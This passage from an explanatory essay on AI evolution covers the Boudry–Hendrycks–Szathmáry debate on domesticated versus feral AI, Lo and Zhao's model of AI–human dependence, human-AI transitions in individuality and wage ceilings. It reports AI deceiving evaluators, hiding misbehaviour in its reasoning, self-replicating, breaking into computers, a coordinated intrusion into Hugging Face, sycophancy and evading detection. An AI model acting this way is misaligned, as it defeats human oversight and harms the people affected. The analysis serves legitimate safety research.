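The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in 2025, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows. They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck. Some populations are textbook cases of natural selection, and others barely qualify. Boudry and Friederich think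 AI is far from the textbook case in several respects:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Origin of changes | Random mutation and recombination | Engineers who can partly foresee the effects |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

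Not all of these differences are reassuring. Methods of avoiding oversight could spread between AI systems as easily as any other improvement, much as antibiotic resistance spreads partly because bacteria pick up genes from unrelated neighbours. Large changes might simply make evolution faster.

Boudry and Friederich rely most on the last row. Dog breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, often by killing dogs that bit people. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeding has made them the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. In their view, he uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI will evolve, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which traits to favor.

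By the usual biological criterion, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By analogy, *domesticated AI* is AI whose copying humans control, and *feral AI* copies itself and competes without such control. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI in 2025 was domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Harris notes that AI systems now do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors, although people still decide which systems get computing power.

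Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that feral AI would be a grave danger, because many generations of unsupervised competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown.

They add that an AI clever enough to escape human control would probably plan its own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. But selection can continue among AIs that plan, just as companies that plan badly still go out of business. If several AI lineages each designed their own successors, the lineages whose successors gained the most land and electricity would come to outnumber the rest, even if they had all planned carefully.

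### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute moved to PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, in April 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without them. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral animals.

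The trio's main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that developers choose AI for its intelligence, which affects whether people can control it, while breeders chose traits that don't affect control, like the colour of a coat or the taste of milk. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. That shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming more rebellious. But a chess computer can only choose moves, and the comparison would be fairer if it could also write software and rent servers.

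Boudry made a shorter version of his case in a PNAS commentary, and the trio replied in July. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but Boudry considers the trio's view of how close it is "overstated".

### Who controls the copying

One of the trio's examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. They see it as a small step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming exercises, and that the tests largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is still breeding, but it selects for the ability to write better agents, one of the skills a feral AI would need.

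The trio's stronger point concerns downloadable models, which users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and alter. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they call the result "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs without central direction, and because they wanted different things, no single type took over. A world of varied AIs may be less likely to converge on one greedy type. But in the example above, engineers had to retrain one in eleven of the offending systems in every generation. A single company could do that with its own product, but with thousands of independent breeders, nobody could do it unless most of them agreed to help.

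AI systems may also start copying themselves. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies of themselves. The paper accepts that evolution did not produce these abilities, but points out that they would allow AI to reproduce outside human control. Copying alone is not enough for evolution, however. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without evolving because their copies are identical.

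Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or through malice, and containment would be hard to rely on after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. So the two sides disagree more about when humans will lose control of some AI copying, and how bad that would be, than about whether it will happen.

Partial control of feral AI copies could make matters worse. Suppose a million are running, and 1,000 of them can hide from detection. A clean-up that removes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones leaves 999 ordinary and 1,000 hidden. The share that can hide has gone from a tenth of a percent to half. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. For this reason, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, calls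 for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", a level of control that people have not achieved over the reproduction of cats.

### Selecting on outward behaviour

Even a breeder with full control over copying has to decide which systems to copy. The trio argue in their reply that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge it by what it does, without understanding how it works inside. Such evaluation may miss rare disasters. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, 10,000 test runs have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If the system then handles ten million tasks a day, it would do something catastrophic about ten times a day.

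Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, picking the dogs they liked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich admit in an earlier paper that this sometimes went wrong, and that potato breeders, for example, often ended up with poisonous varieties. A poisonous potato harms whoever eats it before the breeder throws the variety away, but a capable AI could do more damage before anyone withdrew it.

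Unlike a potato, an AI might also work out which traits its breeder is looking for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. They also think deception could evolve only if it built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

Harris's model suggests that AI systems need not be selfish at the start. In the model, programs with no intentions design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program gets for doing so. Suppose that people score each system out of ten. An honest system does work worth 8 and gets 8. Another does work worth 7 but presents it so well that it looks 2 points better, so it gets 9 and a larger share of the computing power. Harris proves that if deception adds to the score in this way, evolution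 will favour systems that are both capable and deceptive, even though humans control every allocation.

The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Without these assumptions, fitness need not rise and could even fall to zero, because long-run success depends on a system's whole line of descendants, and a system that scores well today may design poor successors. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any ability to adapt to what humans do.

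There is evidence that language models already deceive, which Boudry attributes to their training on human writing. He argues that they produce deceptive text where a story would call for it, as they would produce declarations of love in a romance. He also argues that once a model is in use, fooling people does not affect whether it is copied. This is doubtful for a commercial product, because people keep and recommend an assistant that they believe has done well, and developers take that into account when they build the next one.

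Harris also points out that AI companies retrain models when they discover deception, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. That must help, but only against the deception the companies discover. If retraining removes clumsy lies and leaves clever ones, later generations will lie better. The trio have the stronger case, though neither side can say how quickly the problem would grow.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, so that there is no human judge to fool. This could work for proving theorems or writing fast code, but it is hard to think of a similar test for whether a system would leave people their farmland when it no longer had to.

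### Markets as breeders

Hendrycks argues that competition largely removes the difference between selection by a breeder and natural selection. A manager who adopts an AI because every rival has one isn't really making a choice. In an appendix, he concludes that nearly all industrial AI development is already natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators require them. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode standards. So a market can select for safety if customers, courts and regulators demand it.

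They concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. Another difference is that an air crash kills the airline's own customers, in public and all at once. If a company lets AI agents run its warehouses without human supervision, its customers get cheaper goods. Any harm may come to other people years later, when nobody remembers how to run a warehouse.

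The people doing the selecting also change after a system leaves the laboratory. The trio note that a company may select for docility, while the platforms that later run the system may select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but compares it to the tobacco industry, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. The cigarettes had no purpose of their own, and the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit. If he is right, the remedy is to regulate whoever does the selecting, which is easier than fighting something that evolves by itself.

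*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic (given to flattering its users) rather than dominant. But sycophancy is also one of Hendrycks's examples, because a system that tells people what they want to hear only appears useful. Few users would ask for flattery if they thought about it, yet their choices have produced systems that flatter them. Still, flattering people is not the same as competing with them for land.

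The larger problem with relying on domestication to prevent displacement is that tame animals displace wild ones. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the total weight of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Farmers wanted beef and milk, so they cleared forests for pasture, and the animals that lived there lost their homes. Cows did not need to be selfish for this to happen. Perfectly obedient AI could take land and electricity from people in the same way if its owners kept expanding it. People who owned none of it would lose out first. Other writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a similar loss of human influence through many small, voluntary steps.

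Even if Boudry is right that markets domesticate AI, premise 3 might still hold, with AI and its owners together as the competitor.

### Feral AI and how to recognise it

Boudry expects feral AI to lead to an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Domesticated AI would help hunt down the feral kind.

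Feral AI would probably begin at a disadvantage. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive there, but also shows that many thrive anyway.

Parasites and predators need the species they live on. If rats become scarce, so do the owls that eat them, and the rats can recover. A competitor for the same resources doesn't depend on the other population, so it can keep growing after that population has gone. The HUN-REN summary argues that because AI and humans share resources, an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert some that people need to live. Such a system would not have to be more intelligent than people, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

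Boudry mentions one exception to his rule, the extinction of many large animals by early humans. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. That defence works only if the domesticated AI is at least as capable as the feral AI and stays loyal, which again raises the question of whether breeders can tell a loyal system from one that only looks loyal.

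The trio invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing a threat that may be irreversible. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from coal smoke, and the AstraZeneca vaccine was suspended over blood clots even though COVID-19 caused more of them. Even so, he supports the trio's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

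Such a ban would need a way of telling when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties:

- *Replication:* the system can start new copies of itself.
- *Heredity:* prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
- *Variation:* the system can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself.
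- *Selection:* test scores, sales, user attention or success at evading controls affect which versions last.
- *Access:* it can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution.

A coding assistant might have four of these and still be unable to start a copy of itself. Rana and Singh worry about systems that are acquiring all of them, and mention an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. They want developers to record each system's ancestry and release it only if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must be unable to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and it must pass shutdown tests set in advance.

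This is more practical than asking whether AI has become "truly Darwinian". Both sides could accept the list, because it covers the step from domesticated to feral that they agree is dangerous. But Rana and Singh do not say how much variation is too much, or how many copies a system may start before it counts as replicating. And a developer can keep ancestry records only for the copies it knows about, so the records would stop when a system went feral.

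## Could mutual dependence protect humans?

AI systems that could not keep running without people would harm themselves by displacing them, as owls would by eating every rat. Butler based his hope that machines would treat people kindly on *mutual dependence*, in which each population needs the other to persist.

But natural selection favours whatever reproduces faster now, regardless of later consequences. An AI lineage that harmed people could outgrow its rivals for as long as the people lasted, even if every lineage collapsed afterwards. Lo and Zhao built a model, published in November 2026, to find out whether dependence would favour lineages that treat people well.

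### Why helping people could pay

A "system" in the model is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI. Systems in the same lineage share software and data centres, so they can all fail together, for example after a power shortage or an order to shut down. The model runs in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. In a normal cycle, a system can put everything it earns into making more systems, or spend part of its earnings on something that benefits people, such as public health. After a shared failure, it has successors only if someone restores it.

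A lineage gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people if every lineage shares the benefits. Suppose one lineage helps to run hospitals, and healthier people then build more data centres. All lineages can use the data centres, but only the lineage that helped has spent resources on the hospitals. It therefore grows more slowly than its rivals, and its share of the AI population keeps shrinking.

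This changes if people restore helpful systems first. Suppose that helping costs a system 10 percent of its successors in a normal cycle, that one cycle in 50 brings a shared failure, and that people restore only the systems that helped:

- A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure, and then disappears.
- A lineage in which every system helps comes through the failure whole. But 49 normal cycles with 10 percent fewer successors have left it at less than 1 percent of the size it could have reached.
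- A lineage in which a fifth of the systems help in each cycle gives up only 2 percent per normal cycle and loses four fifths of its systems in the failure. It still ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

Helping people works like insurance against a failure, and the lineage that does best helps somewhat but not too much. None of the systems has to care about people or foresee the failure.

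### How much help natural selection favours

If people offer only restoration, with no extra rewards in normal times, the share of helpful systems that natural selection favours in the long run is

```
f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,   with r = 2s − 1
```

- f is the share of a lineage's systems that help people in a given cycle. If the formula gives a negative number, f is 0, and if it gives more than 1, f is 1.
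- p is the chance of a shared failure in a cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of a system's growth in a normal cycle.
- s is the accuracy with which people target their restoration. They restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s.
- r is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they restore systems at random, in which case f is 0.
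- h_H is the number of successors that human restoration gives a system after a failure.
- h_A is the number of successors that the system would have after a failure without human help.

The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance. The next term subtracts the restoration that selfish systems get by mistake, and the last one subtracts what AI can do for itself. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, p/c is 0.20, so even under perfect conditions only a fifth of the systems would help:

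| Accuracy of targeting (s) | AI self-repair compared with human capacity (h_A/h_H) | Share that helps (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

With these values of p and c, people have to be right about 86 percent of the time for natural selection to favour any help. Even if they are always right, help disappears once AI's ability to repair itself reaches about a fifth of theirs.

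More reliable AI is also less helpful in this model. If engineers cut the chance of a failure from 2 to 1 percent, the helpful share at 90 percent accuracy falls from 0.08 to zero, because the insurance is no longer worthwhile.

It is hard to say how accurate people would be. Pea plants have a comparable problem with the bacteria in their roots, which supply them with nitrogen in return for food. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* describes experiments in which the plants had to form nodules to house the bacteria before they could distinguish normal ones from mutants that supplied no nitrogen. People can test an AI before they restore it, but testing gets harder if AI systems learn to look helpful, as in Harris's model.

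People can do better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, with data, hardware or money. Natural selection then favours complete helpfulness once r times the reward is at least as large as the growth a system loses by helping. If targeting is 90 percent accurate and helping reduces growth by 10 percent, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a system's normal growth would be enough. Accurate targeting here favours helpfulness as kinship does among animals, even though people are not related to AI, which was Hendrycks's reason for dismissing kinship as a protection. However, the rewards would come out of human resources and make AI grow faster.

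### Enough help for humans to survive

An AI population that helps people a little may still destroy them. Lo and Zhao represent the effect of AI on human growth with an equation that, with simpler letters, is

```
human growth rate = g + E × [f × G − (1 − f) × D]
```

Here g is the growth rate without AI, G is the good done by helpful activity and D is the damage done by selfish activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI systems per person. If E can rise without limit, humans keep growing only if f is above

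```
f_required = D / (G + D)
```

If E has an upper limit E_max, the numerator becomes D − g/E_max, so the threshold is a little lower. Below the threshold, the human population eventually falls to zero if AI can outgrow people without their help.

In the best case above, where f is 0.20, people survive only if helpful activity does more than four times as much good as selfish activity does damage. At 90 percent accuracy, it has to do about twelve times as much good as the damage. Survival also requires more accurate targeting than getting some help does. If the threshold is 0.10, people must be right about 92 percent of the time to survive, compared with about 86 percent to get some help.

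Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of failure rates, costs, accuracies and thresholds, all with AI that could not repair itself. The helpful share was above the survival threshold in only 2.4 percent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 percent of normal growth raised this to 36 percent. They chose the ranges for illustration, so neither figure is a probability that humanity will survive. The effects of changing the conditions are more informative. Making any one condition more favourable never raised the 2.4 percent above about 20 percent, but making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 percent.

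### AI that cannot repair itself

In the model, humans are better protected if AI has no ability to recover from failures on its own (h_A = 0). If too few systems help people, the human population shrinks as AI spreads. Fewer people can restore fewer systems, so each shared failure cuts the AI population more deeply. The smaller AI population then does less damage to people, and they can recover. In one simulation, 20 percent of the systems helped, less than the 32 percent people needed. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

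Lo and Zhao prove that AI of this kind cannot drive the human population to zero, as long as E has a limit and people's capacity to restore AI disappears when they do. But in their model, a population can recover from a tiny fraction of its size. A real population reduced to a few hundred might die out by chance, as Badali and Zilman's work suggests.

AI might also need very few people. If a thousand engineers could repair the software for every data centre on Earth, dependence would protect those engineers and whoever fed them, but hardly anyone else, and humanity would be reduced to a remnant.

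AI also doesn't need to be good at self-repair to escape this limit. Suppose a lineage grows by half in every normal cycle and has a shared failure once in 50 cycles. If it has room, it grows more than 400-million-fold between failures, so it could keep growing without human help even if it saved only one system in 100 million from each failure.

### A race that chance can decide

When AI can recover alone, growth and decline in the human population both reinforce themselves. More people can restore more systems, so helping them is more worthwhile to AI, and that help lets the population grow further. If the population shrinks, people have less to offer, so AI helps them less and their numbers fall faster.

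Lo and Zhao simulated this 1,000 times with the same starting populations and settings, varying only when the failures happened. AI's own capacity for repair was substantial, and the initial share of systems that helped humans was too small for humans to survive in the long run. In 52 percent of the runs, the helpful share passed the survival threshold within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that.

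In one run that went well for humans, five failures during the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In a run that went badly, there was only one failure, and AI spread quickly. The human population began to shrink before enough systems were helping, then declined towards zero.

The 52 percent figure depends on the settings and doesn't indicate humanity's actual chances. But the runs suggest that the early decades could matter a great deal, and that deliberately slowing AI's growth during them might help people as much as a lucky series of failures.

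### How dependence wears away

AI can become less dependent on people by investing in its own repair. Suppose a lineage can use resources either to help people, so that they will restore it, or to build robots and backup sites. Natural selection favours whichever produces more recovery for the same resources. In Lo and Zhao's model, a small improvement in the robots can suddenly reduce the share spent on helping people from its full value to zero. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes a similar change in bacteria that needed each other for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and became self-sufficient under stress.

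Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of systems, each system's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows. If AI's capacity for self-repair starts at 1 percent of what people offer each system, the same capacity equals 7 percent once the AI population is seven times as large. In the earlier example with 90 percent accuracy, natural selection then no longer favours AI giving people any help. This loss of helpfulness eventually becomes permanent if AI can grow without people. If it can't, its numbers cannot rise without limit, and failures may reduce them enough for helpfulness to return. Software is a partial exception, since one patch can repair a million systems as easily as ten.

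Clover gives some support to the idea that a partner behaves worse when its help matters less. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* reports that after 33 years of nitrogen fertiliser, one of clover's main bacterial partners was more likely to carry genes that made it a poor partner. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites a study in which differences in crop management, which included more than fertiliser, had little effect on the partnership.

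Humans can also fail to do their part, because checking which systems have been helpful takes time and money, and people who never check get the same benefits. In the earlier example, suppose that some people judge AI perfectly and everyone else restores systems at random. Natural selection then favours any help only if the careful people make at least 71 percent of the decisions. If their judgement is only 90 percent accurate, that threshold rises to 89 percent.

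In Lo and Zhao's model, if the benefits of helpful AI go equally to everyone, careful people do worse than careless ones and eventually disappear. If careful people get something extra, checking can spread, but only once enough of them are doing it. The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, which makes the problem look slower than it is, since people can stop checking within a year if their neighbours stop. It also makes the problem look more hopeless than it is, since a government can pay inspectors out of taxes, as it does for restaurants.

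Finally, people may lose the ability to manage without AI. In a separate formula from Lo and Zhao, the share of people who stay independent equals the chance of an AI breakdown per human generation divided by the fractional reduction in offspring that independence causes. If the chance is 10 percent and the reduction is 30 percent, a third stay independent. As breakdowns become rarer, fewer people stay independent, and humans become less able to refuse computing power to a system that misbehaves.

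### Penalties and their after-effects

While people control which systems get copied, they can punish selfish ones by allowing them fewer successors. Moderate penalties work better than severe ones in the model. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Honest help is then the best strategy only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. A lighter penalty makes selfishness worth the risk, while a heavier one harms misjudged honest systems so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

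In one real case, researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. But the upper limit on useful penalties depends on Lo and Zhao's assumption that pretence always fools the inspectors. If inspectors caught some pretenders, severe penalties would hurt those systems too.

Helpfulness that people have bred into AI may fade once people no longer control how AI is copied. If people restore systems at random and helping reduces a system's copying by 5 percent, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 cycles. The decline is much slower if people accurately target helpful systems, and this could mislead them. In three sets of simulations, an average of at least 87 percent of systems were still helpful during the first human generation after control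 ended, but the long-run shares were between 20 and 48 percent. The change typically took 12 to 45 human generations. Where the long-run share was 20 percent, people needed a third of the systems to help, so they would have seen mostly helpful AI for a long time before they were in danger.

### What the results depend on

Lo and Zhao assume that systems in a lineage act independently, so some can help while others don't. But copies of the same software may well act together, as about 700 agents did in the intrusion into Hugging Face. If all the systems in a lineage must make the same choice in each cycle, the lineage cannot insure itself by having only a few of them help, and natural selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, complete helpfulness wins only if people's targeting is almost perfect. At 90 percent accuracy, selfish lineages win even if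 they cannot repair themselves. With perfect accuracy, helpfulness ends once systems can repair themselves at 0.6 percent of human capacity, compared with 20 percent when they act independently.

The model also has no carrying capacities. When things go well, humans and AI both multiply forever, which limited farmland and electricity would prevent. AI that helped people by curing diseases might still need the land they use to grow food. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they assume how AI affects human growth rather than deriving it from production or resource use. Their results therefore bear on whether AI would treat people well, but not on whether there would be room for both.

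The paper lists other limits. The main results assume that AI adapts at once to whatever behaviour is best for its growth, although the paper's simulations show that this can take many human generations. The modelled AI does not plan, so it cannot flatter or bribe the people who decide what to restore. Nobody has a record of shared failures from which to estimate p, so the thresholds are conditions to watch rather than forecasts.

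Another difficulty is that the model has one human population with one set of interests. In practice, AI systems would gain from helping whoever owned the spare parts needed to restore them. A company restoring its data centre after a power cut will start with the systems that make it money. Those may be good for its customers but could also take water from the town next door.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

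All these arrangements can break down because people and AI reproduce separately, so either can gain at the other's expense. Partners that can only reproduce together have much less to gain from exploiting each other. Evolution has produced such unions several times. For example, genes joined to form chromosomes, and two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. Biologists call these events *evolutionary transitions in individuality*, because afterwards natural selection acts on the partners as a single individual.

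In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) argues that humans and AI could go through such a transition without anything being put into human genes. Pairs of a person and an AI would have to differ from one another, some pairs would have to leave more offspring than others, and the offspring would have to resemble their parents. A law could bring this about by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Families whose AI gave better advice about health or partners might then have more children, who would inherit the AI along with their parents' genes.

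Rainey expects natural selection on such pairs to make each partner more dependent on the other, until the law is no longer necessary. He supports this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, which researchers mixed in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded the half of the mixtures furthest from an equal balance and started new ones from samples of the rest. After 35 rounds the balanced mixtures were still there. When the researchers chose mixtures at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every one.

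The experiment shows that selection from outside can keep two partners together even when one would otherwise displace the other. Because the researchers never stopped selecting, the experiment does not show that the partners would have stayed together by themselves. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that.

Human families would also be a much slower experiment. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, and AI may go through 25 to 120 cycles of training and deployment in that time. A child who inherited her mother's AI would probably replace it long before having children of her own. If one company updated everyone's AI overnight, the differences between families would vanish, leaving little for natural selection to act on. Rainey himself doubts that the inherited information could be kept free of outside influence, and worries that a state or a religious group might use it to steer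 people's behaviour.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, compares three ways in which humans and AI might grow together:

- AI that does not reproduce becomes a permanent part of the world in which people live and have children. This changes human evolution but does not create a new individual.
- AI lineages that reproduce by themselves form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did. The partners' interests may diverge, so each needs some way to punish or leave the other.
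- Children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a union that begins with something humans made.

He adds that companies might reach this point sooner. If an AI contained all of a firm's routines and decisions, the firm's owners could copy the AI to another city and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that copied themselves best. But such a firm would not depend on its employees' children, because it could hire anyone. If robots became cheaper than workers, the next copy might use robots instead.

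The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's later paper sets out conditions for the transition and does not predict that it will happen. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue containing his earlier article, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue.

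### Would a union count as survival?

The parts of a new individual lose most of their independence. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, human mitochondria now carry the genes for only 13 proteins. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

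His co-author on a related article, the biologist Michael Hochberg, is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. The whole benefited, but humans, unlike the ancestors of mitochondria, have plans for their lives that they could lose along with their autonomy. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes the article's aims as cooperative integration and keeping human agency, but the history of mitochondria suggests that these could conflict.

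Humans and AI could share a reproductive fate without sharing a mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which people and AI can be joined, from the occasional use of a tool to a single system that maintains and revises memories across both partners. Shi considers the highest level "not established". A person can depend completely on a navigation app without the app becoming part of her mind. So people in a human-AI individual might go on thinking and feeling much as they do now, while something else decided where they lived and whether they had children.

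This would count as loss of control, not extinction, on the grades of displacement. It might become harder to classify after thousands of generations if natural selection had changed people as much as it changed the ancestors of mitochondria. Shi's recommendations for present-day AI suggest one test of how far this process has gone, which is whether people can still reject, reinterpret or delete the memories the AI stores for them.

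Even a complete union of humans and AI might not be permanent. Many insects rely on bacteria that live inside their bodies and pass from mother to offspring. *Unity Makes Strength*, a review of these partnerships, describes many cases in which insects lost a partner whose genes had decayed and acquired a healthier one. In some aphids, yeasts have replaced the bacteria. An individual made of humans and AI could likewise replace its human part if machines became better at what the humans did.

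## Could humans survive as workers for a superior intelligence?

Humans could be useful to a superior intelligence without merging with it. A *delegated worker* is a human who carries out tasks that a more capable intelligence assigns, in return for the means to live. Some AI agents already hire people for errands. To survive this way, a person would have to earn at least a *subsistence wage*, the lowest pay a person can live on.

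### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

It may seem that a rival that is better at every task would never hire anyone. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817, in a theory of trade between countries, why this doesn't follow. *Comparative advantage* is the ability to do a task at a lower cost in other tasks forgone, even when another party does every task better. Suppose that a rival and a person can each grow grain or clean solar panels:

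| | Grain grown in an hour | Panels cleaned in an hour | Grain given up to clean one panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 100 kg | 20 | 5 kg |
| Person | 1 kg | 4 | 0.25 kg |

The rival is 100 times as good as the person at farming and 5 times as good at cleaning. But the rival could grow 5 kilograms of grain in the time it takes to clean one panel, while the person could grow only a quarter of a kilogram in the time she takes. Suppose the rival gives her 1 kilogram of grain for each panel she cleans. In ten hours she cleans 40 panels and earns 40 kilograms, when she could have grown only 10. The rival spends 24 minutes growing that grain and saves two hours of cleaning, so both are better off.

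Both do better than they could alone. If the person has a field, she can grow 10 kilograms a day on her own, so she never has to accept less than that. But if the rival has covered the field with panels, she is better off accepting any pay, however low.

The rival may also get better at cleaning. Once it can clean 20,000 panels an hour, each panel it cleans means growing only 5 grams less grain, so it has no reason to pay her more than that per panel. If she has no field, she can then earn at most 0.2 kilograms of grain in a ten-hour day, and a person needs about 0.7 kilograms a day to live.

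Comparative advantage therefore gives the rival a reason to trade, but it doesn't guarantee a subsistence wage. Matthew Barnett makes this point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can replace human workers in every task. He notes that anyone can find a job by agreeing to work for nothing. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

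### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine does in one hour what a person does in ten, and costs $2 an hour to build and run. An employer can get ten hours of human work from the machine for $2, so no employer will pay the person more than $0.20 an hour. Even if half the workers retired, that limit would not rise, because employers would use more machines.

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, gives a general formula for mental work that AI can do without a person's help:

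```
wage ≤ λ × k × r
```

- λ is the number of hours of AI work that equal one hour of human work. In the example it is 0.1.
- k is the computing power needed for an hour of AI work, measured in hours of use of one chip.
- r is the price of renting the chip for an hour.

At 2024–2025 prices, Zhu puts the ceiling at $0.05 to $0.20 an hour for simple tasks that a small model can handle, and $1 to $10 an hour for tasks that need a leading model. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on k, which is hard to measure. Better software lowers k, which lowers the ceiling.

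Zhu argues, contrary to a common view, that wages need not fall to zero just because anyone can copy an AI for free. Each copy needs a chip to run on, and chips need factories, electricity, water and land. How much people could earn therefore depends on how scarce computing power is. If its price doubled, the ceiling on wages would double too.

### When machines are scarce

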